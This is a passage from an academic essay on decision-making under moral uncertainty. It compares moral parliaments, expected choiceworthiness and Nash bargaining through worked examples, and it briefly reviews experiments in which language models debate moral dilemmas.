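Newberry and Ord try out the proposal on Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views:

| View | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, but clams hardly at all | 30 | Linguine |
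| Animal Welfare: all animals count, including clams | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

My Favourite Theory selects the pie, while My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which she is 50 per cent sure is permissible. Newberry and Ord expect MEC to favour the curry, because a pig's death plausibly matters more than a slightly less enjoyable dinner. They think the parliament would probably choose the curry too, since no delegate strongly objects to it and the Animal Welfare delegates have good reason to persuade the others against the linguine. They admit that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

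The argument for the curry is weaker than it looks, because the Animal Welfare delegates have a reason to persuade the Vertebrate Welfare delegates but nothing to offer them on this decision. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer linguine to curry. They would give up linguine for a lower chance of pork pie, but only the Human Welfare delegates can lower that chance, and they like curry least of all. Linguine is the first or joint first choice of 50 delegates and the second choice of another 40, so it looks like the more natural compromise. Choosing the curry means holding that the strong objection of ten delegates outweighs the mild preferences of seventy, and the parliament was supposed to avoid comparing strength of preference between theories. The Animal Welfare delegates would have a better chance if they could offer votes on some other decision.

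### The parliament writes a reference

The manager who has to write a reference for a weak colleague has numbers, so her parliament is easier to work out. It has 60 utilitarian delegates, 25 deontological ones and 15 from the virtue-based theory. If they make no deal, each delegate votes for the option that scores 10 on his or her theory. The false letter then has a 60 per cent chance, the blunt letter 25 per cent, and the talk followed by a truthful letter 15 per cent. Each theory values this lottery on its own scale:

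- Utilitarian: 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 4 = 6.6
- Deontological: 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 7 = 3.55
- Virtue-based: 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5

Suppose a delegate now proposes that everyone vote for the talk, which would give the theories 4, 7 and 10 for certain. The deontological and virtue delegates would gladly agree, but the utilitarians refuse because 4 is less than the 6.6 they expect without a deal. The false letter keeps its 60 votes and wins the plurality.

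Proportional chances voting is designed to encourage compromise, but here it requires a higher utilitarian score for the compromise than MEC does. The utilitarian delegates would accept the motion only if their theory scored the talk above about 7.1. Under MEC, with all three columns read as one scale, a score above about 4.6 would have been enough. The larger party has a good fallback under proportional chances voting, so it can hold out for a compromise that is nearly as good for it as winning.

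However, the false letter wins only if the utilitarian delegates vote as a bloc. Suppose the 25 deontological delegates offer to move from the blunt letter to the talk if 13 utilitarians also move to the talk. The false letter would then have 47 votes and the talk 53. The expected value would be 0.47 × 10 + 0.53 × 4 = 6.82 for the utilitarian theory, 3.71 for the deontological theory and 5.3 for the virtue-based theory. All three theories do better than they would with no deal, so the delegates should accept.

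But there is no lottery. The manager counts the votes, sees that the talk has won by 53 to 47, and talks to her colleague. The utilitarian delegates get an outcome worth 4 to them, when they could have had the false letter, worth 10, by refusing to negotiate. Slightly different terms would have led to the same outcome. If all the deontological votes move to the talk, the deal benefits both sides when between 11 and 16 utilitarians join them, which gives the talk between 51 and 56 votes.

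So the same parliament can recommend either letter, depending on whether delegates may split their votes. Tricking delegates with the pretence can't wrong their theory, as Sepielli's reply to Lockhart about fairness would suggest, but it does weaken the method's appeal, which was that the person does what her delegates would agree to. In this example, the utilitarian delegates agreed only to a 53 per cent chance of the talk, not to the talk itself.

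### What a parliament can do that an average cannot

The delegates never compare scores across theories. If the manager rescaled the utilitarian column to run from 0 to 1,000, the utilitarian delegates would still accept and refuse the same deals, but MEC would need a new exchange rate between utilitarianism and the other theories.

For the same reason, a theory on which more is at stake gets no extra seats. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Under MEC, a person with a tiny credence in this theory could have to live their whole life by it, which philosophers call fanaticism. In the parliament, a credence of 1 per cent gives the theory one delegate in a hundred, who has to choose which issues are worth contesting.

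Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose there are two theories. Option A scores 10 on the first and 1 on the second, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. Many people would feel that neither A nor B is good enough, because each is barely acceptable on a theory they take seriously. MEC never selects C, however the weights are divided, because at least one of A and B always has a weighted average of 5.5 or more.

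But delegates who expect a lottery would also reject C. With 50 delegates on each side, the lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to both theories, and with any other split it is worth more than 5.5 to one of them. A parliament with a different voting rule might choose C, but under proportional chances voting it has no reason to. If C scored 6 on both theories, an evenly divided parliament would choose it, and so would MEC with equal weights. The parliament's remaining advantage is that the delegates could find C without first agreeing on a common scale.

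### The circle returns

Newberry and Ord regard the parliament's potential for cyclic preferences as a major defect. Under the three equally credible theories discussed earlier, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. Negotiation does not remove this cycle, because when only two of the options are available, every vote that helps one side hurts the other and the delegates have nothing to trade.

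No utility function fits these choices, so a parliament that votes on decisions as they arise cannot replace one in the descriptive sense. Voting on all three options together doesn't help either. Each gets a third of the votes, and none can serve as a compromise because each is the worst outcome according to one of the theories.

Taking decisions separately also prevents delegates from giving way on an early question that matters little to their theory in exchange for getting their way on a later one that matters a great deal. As a result, the person may carry out a series of acts that every theory ranks below another series open to her. Putting more decisions into a single negotiation reduces this problem but makes the negotiation much harder to work out.

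Newberry and Ord think that some intransitivity may be almost unavoidable for a rule that resists fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty about facts must be reckless in pursuing tiny chances of enormous gains, too timid about them, or intransitive. If the result carries over to moral uncertainty, intransitivity would still be a problem, but MEC could avoid it only by being reckless or too timid.

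### Whether every rule is a parliament

The other rules can also be described as parliaments. Under my favourite theory, the largest party has absolute power. Under my favourite option, delegates use a form of approval voting, in which they vote for every option they find permissible and may not make deals. Under MEC, they use range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins, again without deals. Disagreements about how to compare theories become disagreements about how delegates should score options. The rules might require them to use a shared scale, for instance, or to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1.

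Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this could be a problem. If every rule is a parliament, the advice to "ask your inner parliament" doesn't favor any particular rule, and specifying the best parliament may be as hard as specifying the ideal form of government.

The objection succeeds against the general idea of a parliament, but not against the version with proportional chances voting. Suppose the manager's talk scored 6 instead of 4 on the utilitarian theory. On a common scale, MEC would choose the talk, with 6.85 against 6.0 for the false letter. Utilitarian delegates voting as a block would still refuse, because the lottery would then be worth 6.9 to them. The two rules differ because the delegates compare an offer with what they would get if talks failed, and MEC includes no such comparison. Without negotiation, a parliament is only another way to describe an existing rule.

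Designers can overlook this when they build such a system. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler 2023) proposed that language models act as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question, the other delegates revise it, and all of them score the finished answers between 0 and 1. The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the winner. But the answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence, wins, so the final choice is MEC with a stipulated common scale. Any compromise has to come from the revisions, and Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring.

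### The same delegates under different rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that helps to answer the partly empirical question of how much the choice of rule matters. The user gives seats to worldviews and chooses among 19 invented charitable projects. Each worldview has settings for whose welfare counts, how much future people matter, what makes a life go well and how much risk is acceptable. Each project has settings for its benefits and their scale. The program uses these settings to calculate how strongly each worldview favours each project, then divides a budget by the rule the user selects.

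In one exercise, the team chose delegates to reflect the moral views of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey, 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with other views that judge acts by their consequences, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. The delegates considered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and the prevention of global catastrophes.

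| Rule | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Follows the worldview with the most seats | Preventing catastrophes |
| MEC | Takes the highest credence-weighted average | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Eliminates the project with the fewest first places until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve any budget worth at least 80 per cent of their ideal one | A spread across areas |
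| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share of the money | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Worldviews start with their own shares and make deals that benefit all parties | Almost the same as the marketplace |

The delegates and their preferences were the same in every row. Part of the contrast arises because delegates under ranked choice voting pick a single project, so they could not have spread the money. The tool assumes by default that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the one before, which favours spreading, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption.

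Plurality voting is missing from the table because it would usually add little. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the tool, explains that when there are many ways to divide a budget, each worldview tends to have a different favourite, so the largest party wins and the result matches that of the "my favourite theory" method. This applies to plurality voting without negotiation. The pretended lottery gives the largest party a reason to negotiate.

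The survey recorded which view people identified with most, not how uncertain each person was, and the team had to decide how to turn broad labels into delegates. The team also warns that deontologists may care about whether a project is permissible rather than how much value it has, and may behave differently in a parliament than the program assumes. But these doubts concern the inputs, and the rules give different results even when the inputs are held fixed.

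The rules can diverge less with other worldviews and projects. In Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, six worldviews with equal numbers of seats divide money among projects against infectious disease. MEC gives slightly more than half to vaccine projects. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as well off as possible, moves the budget towards antiviral drugs, and two rules that fund only one project both choose vaccine outreach. A person might face a decision on which most of the rules agree. Otherwise, she needs a reason for choosing a particular rule, separate from her reasons for allocating the seats as she did.

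### Bargaining and changing one's mind

Delegates who bargain keep their aims. A deontologist may vote for the truthful letter to keep the false one from winning, but she still thinks the blunt letter is best. Members of real parliaments also deliberate, offering each other reasons and sometimes changing their minds about what is worth wanting.

Deliberation among delegates fits awkwardly into a model of moral uncertainty because it can change the number of seats a theory holds without changing the person's credence in it. If her credence in utilitarianism is 0.60, utilitarians start with 60 of 100 seats, but they would hold 70 if they persuaded ten deontologists. She should raise her credence and reallocate the seats herself if the argument was good, and should want the delegates to ignore it if it was merely persuasive. She should therefore do her own reflection before allocating the seats,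 and the delegates should then bargain.

Experiments with language models give some idea of what can happen when a group relies on discussion instead. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first answered alone. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemmas in groups of two or three for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

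Groups of identical copies were more willing to break the rule than one copy alone. If discussion only averaged the members' opinions, the ratings should have been about the same. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by an estimated 1.4 (0.31 in log-odds). The effect came from "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to his death to save five others, where discussion multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (0.594 in log-odds). In "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as through a switch, the researchers found no significant change.

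All six models moved in the same direction on the personal dilemmas, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Discussion can therefore move a group to a position that none of its members started with. But the agents in each group were copies of one model with no assigned views, rather than advocates of rival theories, and they had nothing to trade. The experiment provides evidence about deliberation, but very little evidence of how a parliament of bargainers would behave.

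In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had one language model play a panel of six characters with rival views, including a consequentialist, a virtue ethicist and an intensive-care nurse. They debated how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients, then voted in secret. For a second debate, he replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser. Both panels voted four to two to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a weighted lottery. Yet three of the four characters who sat on both panels changed their votes. In the first debate, the consequentialist wanted doctors to be free to move ventilators to patients with better prospects. In the second, it gave more weight to lawsuits and lost public trust, and voted for the winning policy.

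A bargainer might also vote differently on a different panel, but the consequentialist had recalculated what was best on its own theory. Each panel held only one debate, so some of the changes may be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which three models debated who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts that people had described on Reddit. When the models answered simultaneously in pairs, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of cases, depending on its opponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent.

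When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to go along with what others had already said, and the order of speaking affected the verdicts. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the values the models appealed to also grew by 30 to 60 per cent. These models had no theories to represent either, but the result matters for anyone who hopes that imagined delegates can reach a wise answer by talking. Influence in those debates went to the participant that was slow to change its verdict or that spoke at the right moment, whereas in a moral parliament it is supposed to depend on credence.

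## The case for bargaining without votes

In the parliament, a vote decides what the person does and also gives each party something to trade. Bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies which agreement people reach when several would benefit them all, does not require a vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt built the first detailed bargaining model for moral uncertainty. In their model, each theory has one delegate, and the person's credence in the theory determines how much that delegate's gains count in the final agreement.

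The model starts from the theories, a utility function for each, the person's credences and the options open to her, including lotteries between options. It also needs a disagreement point, which is a list of scores, one for each theory, that stands for what happens if the talks fail. Write uᵢ(a) for the score of option a on theory i, dᵢ for that theory's disagreement score and pᵢ for the credence in it. The Nash bargaining solution is the option that leaves no theory below its disagreement score and makes this product as large as possible:

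(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

The mathematician John Nash published the original rule, without the exponents, in 1950. Multiplying gains favours dividing them evenly. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare an agreement that gives two bargainers gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The total is 8 in both cases, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the even agreement. With exponents, the rule compares percentage changes in the gains, weighted by credence. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, a 2 per cent rise in the first theory's gain roughly offsets a 3 per cent fall in the second's.

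### Why multiply

Nash derived the product from four conditions on what a reasonable agreement would be:

- Scale invariance: stretching or shifting one party's utility scale makes no difference to the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no available option is a Pareto improvement on the agreement.
- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen leaves the agreement as it was.

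For two parties, the proof starts with the option that has the largest product of gains. By scale invariance, one can set both disagreement scores to 0 and both parties' scores for this option to 1. No available option can then have scores totaling more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. If every pair of scores totaling 2 or less were available, the parties' positions would be interchangeable. By symmetry they would gain equally, and by Pareto optimality they would settle on (1, 1). Removing the added options doesn't change the agreement, because the parties chose none of them, so they also settle on (1, 1) in the original problem.

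Giving a theory with a credence of 0.60 more influence than one with 0.15 requires dropping the symmetry condition. The remaining conditions then permit many sets of exponents, much as Harsanyi's theorem permitted many sets of weights. But unlike Harsanyi's weights, the exponents don't depend on the theories' scales, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can set them equal to the credences.

The fourth condition is the most contested. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that a party may reasonably aspire to more when its best possible outcome improves, even if nobody expects that outcome to be chosen. Bargaining theorists who agree can use a rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave such rivals aside, so their results apply to Nash's rule, not to bargaining in general.

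### Scales, copies and theories that don't care

If the manager with the weak colleague rewrites the utilitarian scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000, she multiplies every option's product by 100^0.60, so the winner doesn't change. The winner also stays the same if she divides utilitarianism into three identical copies with a credence of 0.20 each, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.6. The same division changed which letter "my favourite theory" selected.

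However, the product rule fails when a theory has no preferences at all. Greaves's lecture slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, list this as an open problem. Suppose the manager gives a 1 per cent credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. That theory's delegate has a gain of zero whatever the manager does, so every option has a product of zero and the rule gives her almost no guidance.

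She could leave a completely indifferent theory out of the talks. But if the theory slightly prefers the blunt letter, scale invariance gives its delegate the full bargaining weight of the 1 per cent, just as it would if the preference were extremely strong. A theory's influence therefore jumps from nothing to its full share as soon as it has the slightest preference, because this kind of bargaining never compares one theory's units with another's.

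### If the talks fail

When a union and an employer negotiate, there is usually a fact about what follows if they don't agree, such as a strike. Imaginary delegates have no such fact behind them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something the philosopher chooses so that the whole theory gives good answers, and they consider several candidates:

- each theory gets the worst score it could get from any of the options;
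- a lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and that theory's favourite option is carried out (the "random dictator");
- the person does nothing, or does whatever would be best apart from morality.

The worst-score version requires care in choosing which options to include, as the case of Abdullah, the grant-maker with four applications, shows. Suppose he has equal credences, so the exponents don't affect the ranking. If he takes the worst scores from only the three serious applications, the disagreement point is (10, 0) and disease eradication wins. If he includes the rat study, the point drops to (−50, 0). Cash transfers then have gains of 60 and 10, disease eradication has gains of 65 and 9, and cash transfers win by 600 to 585. The same reversal was a problem for MEC with normalised ranges, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt favour the same repair, which leaves the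 rat study out.

Bargaining gives a rather disappointing result when two theories disagree about just two options. Suppose the disagreement point is at the worst scores, the options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the person has credence p in the first theory. A lottery that gives the first option a chance of q has the product q^p × (1 − q)^(1−p), which is largest when q = p, so the person draws lots with the credences as the odds. Using the random dictator as the disagreement point gives the same result more directly, since any shift from those odds lowers one theory's expected score.

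Greaves applies this to someone who is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably have her refrain. The bargaining rule would have her eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however wrong meat-eating is according to the second theory. The size of the stakes can make a difference only if the delegates have at least three options.

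### A third option that is nearly as good

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options that score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). Neither theory ranks the middle option first. Let p be the credence in the first theory. A lottery that selects the middle option with probability t, and otherwise the first option, scores 1 − 0.3t on the first theory and 0.7t on the second. If p is at most 0.7, the lottery's Nash product rises until t = 1. By symmetry, the middle option beats any lottery between it and the third option if p is at least 0.3. Nash bargaining therefore selects the middle option with certainty for every credence from 0.3 to 0.7.

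MEC with normalised ranges gives the same interval. The scores already run from 0 to 1 on both theories, so the expected values are p, 0.7 and 1 − p, and the middle option has the highest expected value when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agreement is partly luck, because the middle option gives both theories the same gain, so a small percentage change in either gain is the same number of units. If the middle option scored (0.8, 0.6) instead, the Nash solution would select it for credences from 0.40 to 0.80, and MEC from about 0.33 to 0.75.

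In the original example, the two rules give different results outside the interval. MEC switches from one option to another at a threshold, whereas the Nash solution changes gradually with the person's credence. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, MEC selects the first option for certain, while the Nash solution is a lottery with a one-in-three chance of the first option and a two-in-three chance of the middle one. At 0.9 these odds are reversed, and the chance of the middle option reaches zero only when the person is certain of the first theory.

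Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, is in much the same position as the person in this example. Splitting the drug is nearly the best option on both of her hypotheses. If the disagreement point is set at the worst scores, the Nash solution is to split it as long as her credence that the chimpanzee counts for nothing is between 0.04 and 0.98. Finding this sensible answer doesn't require comparing the two hypotheses' units.

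### The manager rolls a die

The manager's false letter scores (10, 0, 0) on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based theories, the blunt letter (0, 10, 4), and the talk followed by a truthful letter (4, 7, 10). Her credences in the theories are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Suppose that disagreement gives each theory its worst score, 0, and that she has to choose a letter outright. The false letter gains nothing on the deontological theory and the blunt letter gains nothing on the utilitarian one, so both have a product of zero. The truthful letter's product is 4^0.60 × 7^0.25 × 10^0.15, or about 5.28, so bargaining selects it.

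The truthful letter wins too easily. It would win even at a utilitarian credence of 0.99, because any delegate can block the option his or her theory ranks last, however little credence the theory has. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by allowing lotteries. If she writes the false letter with probability x and otherwise the truthful one, the theories' scores are 4 + 6x, 7(1 − x) and 10(1 − x). The product is then proportional to (4 + 6x)^0.60 × (1 − x)^0.40, which is largest at x = 1/3. The product there is about 5.72, and giving the blunt letter any probability would lower it. She should therefore roll a die, write the false letter on a one or a two, and otherwise write the truthful one.

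If her credence in utilitarianism fell and the other two theories shared the remainder in their old proportions, the chance of the false letter would fall steadily and reach zero at a credence of 0.40. MEC would instead switch all at once, at a credence of about 0.57.

If the disagreement point is the random dictator, the theories value it at 6.6, 3.55 and 2.5, as in the parliament. The utilitarian delegate refuses any agreement that gives the false letter a chance below about 0.433, and the deontological delegate refuses any that gives it a chance above about 0.493. Between those limits, the product is largest at about 0.475. If the disagreement point is instead that she sends nothing, which scores −10 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the others, the truthful letter is chosen with certainty.

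| If the delegates fail to agree | Disagreement scores | Chance of the false letter | Chance of the truthful letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst score from the three letters | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 67% |
| A lottery picks one theory to decide | 6.6, 3.55, 2.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| The manager sends nothing | −10, 0, 0 | 0% | 100% |

The manager's credences and her scores for the three letters are the same in every row. The utilitarian delegate does badly in the last row because the utilitarian theory has the most to lose from silence, and a party that fears a breakdown has less bargaining power. So the choice of an imaginary fallback affects the result about as much as the exchange rate between theories did under MEC. Bargaining spares the manager from having to set an exchange rate, but she needs a reason to prefer one fallback to another.

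In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the rule is inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of how it treats lotteries and because its advice depends on how many decisions the delegates negotiate together. They are more favourable to bargaining in the abstract of the published version (2024), where they call it an open question which approach is superior.

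### A market in place of a parliament

Kaczmarek and colleagues think their "moral marketplace" gives a reason for choosing a particular fallback. Each theory's delegate owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Delegates may spend their shares as they like, and they sign a contract only if it benefits everyone who signs. If they don't agree, each spends their own share, as people do when they fail to strike a deal in a shop.

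Their leading case, Torn Up, concerns Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One theory she believes in tells her to fund deworming pills for distant children, and another tells her to fund local soup kitchens. Suppose that she has a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup, and 0.4 in the second, on which the reverse is true. If she spends d per cent on deworming, the theories score her gift as follows:

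- First theory: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d
- Second theory: d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

If the units are comparable, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with d, so under MEC she gives everything to deworming, for an expected choiceworthiness of 340. If her credence in the first theory were 0.49, she would give everything to the soup kitchens.

In the marketplace, one delegate owns 60 per cent of the fortune and the other owns 40 per cent. The two scores always add up to 600, so whatever one delegate gains the other loses, and they have nothing to trade. Jane therefore gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup. Her expected choiceworthiness is 308 instead of 340. A defender of MEC will call this a waste, but that complaint depends on the common unit that Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt. They find the proportional split intuitively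 right, and point out that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently divide their giving in a similar way.

### When each delegate's best move wastes the money

Simply handing out shares would go wrong in another of their cases, Procreation. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is a grave wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the theories these scores:

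CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m (total utilitarianism)

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m (anti-natalism)

Each delegate owns half the money. If both fund their favourite programmes, one fertility and the other contraception, the births created and prevented cancel out, and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If both buy nets, the result is worth 3 on each theory. If only one buys nets, the result is worth −3.5 on that delegate's theory and 6.5 on the other's. So each does better by funding the favourite programme whatever the other does, but when both do this, they get 0 instead of 3. Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas.

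A contract solves the problem. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the delegates maximise CW₁ × CW₂, which equals 9m² − 100(f − c)². The product is largest when m = 1 and f = c = 0, so Jane spends everything on nets.

MEC also selects the nets here if the two scales are treated as one, because the fertility and contraception terms cancel when her credences are equal. The rules differ when her credences are unequal. Suppose her credence in total utilitarianism is 0.7. Without a contract, the scores are now 4 and −4, so the utilitarian delegate would refuse to put everything into nets for a score of 3. Both delegates do better if they drop contraception and put about 34 per cent of the money into fertility and 66 per cent into nets, which gives scores of about 5.4 and −1.4. This split is the Nash solution with equal exponents, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use. MEC puts everything into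 fertility whenever her credence in total utilitarianism is above 0.65.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, an early sketch of the same approach, Plant (2022) thought that a very unequal division of the budget might prevent a deal. If one sub-agent has £1,000 and the other £1, the richer one may prefer to fund its own cause and accept that the other will undo £1 of the work. That is true if the only possible deal is to move the entire budget to the compromise charity. But they could instead each give £1 to that charity, which both would prefer to spending the £2 on cancelling each other out.

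The marketplace is also less demanding than MEC for people who suspect that morality requires a great deal of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who has saved up for a car and mostly accepts a common-sense morality on which giving the money to charity is admirable but optional. He also has some credence in Singer's view that he must donate it, and under MEC that may be enough to rule out buying the car. In the marketplace, the delegate for Singer's view gives away his own share, and the common-sense delegate may spend the rest on the car or give it away, since he finds both acceptable.

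This result fits George's intuitions better than it fits Nash's conditions. Giving everything away is better on Singer's view and no worse on the common-sense one, so by Pareto optimality the delegates ought to agree to it. The Nash product can't decide between the two uses of the money, because the common-sense delegate's gain is always zero and so the product is too. This is Greaves's problem of indifferent theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that both uses are appropriate, which may appeal to readers who want morality to leave people some latitude, but it doesn't follow from the bargaining rule.

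### Choices that nobody can divide

Dividing a fortune into shares doesn't help someone who must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley or let two strangers die. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version of this case, Trolley, she has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which she should push and 0.9 in one that forbids it. They suggest giving each theory's delegate a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals her credence in that theory. The winning delegate decides, and the delegates may sign contracts before the draw.

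In Trolley the theories have nothing to offer each other, so the person pushes the man with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer an alternative in which, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the draw is only a pretence and the person takes the most likely option, which here is not to push.

Contracts make a difference in the case Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. You can fully block either shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If you partly block both, debris kills them all. You find two views equally plausible: Singer's, which says a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's, and one based on Shelly Kagan's work, which says it matters a quarter as much.

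| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to the credences would kill every animal. With lottery tickets instead, Singer's delegate expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, and Kagan's expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Blocking neither shaft guarantees them 16 and 8, so they sign a contract to block neither, which is the Nash solution.

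The case shows less clearly that bargaining and MEC disagree. Both views value a giraffe at 1, which gives them a natural common scale. On that scale, blocking the canaries' shaft averages 12.5 and blocking neither averages 12, so MEC favors blocking the canaries' shaft. But Kaczmarek and colleagues also state that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if you block neither. By their own values, that outcome is worth 18 on one view and 9 on the other, an average of 13.5, so MEC agrees with the bargain. The delegates choose to block neither on both sets of figures.

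The marketplace's distinctive fallback is available only when there is something to divide, because lottery tickets turn it back into the random dictator. The manager can't divide a letter. With equal exponents, her delegates would agree to a chance of about 0.46 for the false letter and 0.54 for the truthful one. If she chooses the more probable option instead of randomising, she sends the truthful letter, and the utilitarian delegate gets none of the 46 per cent chance he bargained for. The parliament's pretended lottery has the same problem. When only two options are available, choosing the more probable one amounts to siding with the majority of credence, so the circle of A, B and C can return.

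Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the exponents equal, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credences as exponents, a difference Kaczmarek and colleagues regard as unimportant for their purposes. One argument for equal exponents is that the credences have already determined the shares, so using them again as exponents would count them twice. But equal exponents make the result depend on how theories are counted. If the manager divides utilitarianism into three identical copies, each with a third of its tickets, the utilitarian gain enters the product three times and the false letter's chance rises from about 0.46 to 0.48. The change is small, but it comes only from relabelling, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents prevent it.

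### Property rights without a Nash product

A closely related proposal drops the Nash solution altogether. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also gives each theory's delegate a share of the person's resources, including working time. In his example, Kathleen divides her credence between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations. Suppose the first theory calls for money and the second calls above all for climate researchers. The delegate for future generations can then buy working hours from the health delegate and pay with the salary. Kathleen might end up working partly as a climate researcher and partly as a software developer, and giving all her spare money to health charities.

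Lloyd objects that the Nash solution penalises risk-averse theories. Suppose a woman has credences of 0.6 in a health theory and 0.4 in a future theory, and h is the percentage of her donations that goes to health. The health theory is risk-averse and assigns h a score of √(h/100), while the future theory assigns it 1 − h/100. Under the random dictator, the health theory's expected score is 0.6, because there is a 60 per cent chance that h is 100 and otherwise it is 0. A guaranteed h of 36 would give the same score, since √0.36 = 0.6. The health delegate will therefore accept much less than 60 per cent to avoid the gamble. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives health only about half the money. If the disagreement point is instead each theory's worst score, health gets about 43 per cent.

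A theory arguably shouldn't lose part of its budget because it is cautious about gambles. The marketplace avoids that penalty here because its fallback is the 60–40 split itself, and any change would hurt one side. But the Nash solution still needs a utility function for each theory, and Lloyd wants to include theories that have none.

His replacement, Position Maximin, uses only rankings. It considers the options that are Pareto optimal and at least as good for everyone as disagreement. Each delegate first lists only their favourite of these, and then all the delegates add their next choices at the same pace until some option is on every list. If one delegate ranks X over Y over Z and another ranks them in the opposite order, the method selects Y.

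This works without utilities, but it makes the result depend on how many options there are. If we add X′ and X″, two slight variants of X that the first delegate ranks just below X and the second just above it, the first delegate's ranking becomes X, X′, X″, Y, Z. The second's is still the reverse, and they meet at X″ instead of Y. The first delegate gains a great deal from options that barely differ from X. Lloyd handles money and time by assuming a privileged way to measure them, in dollars or hours, but letters and mineshafts have no such measure. He adopts Position Maximin only tentatively, as one promising rule.

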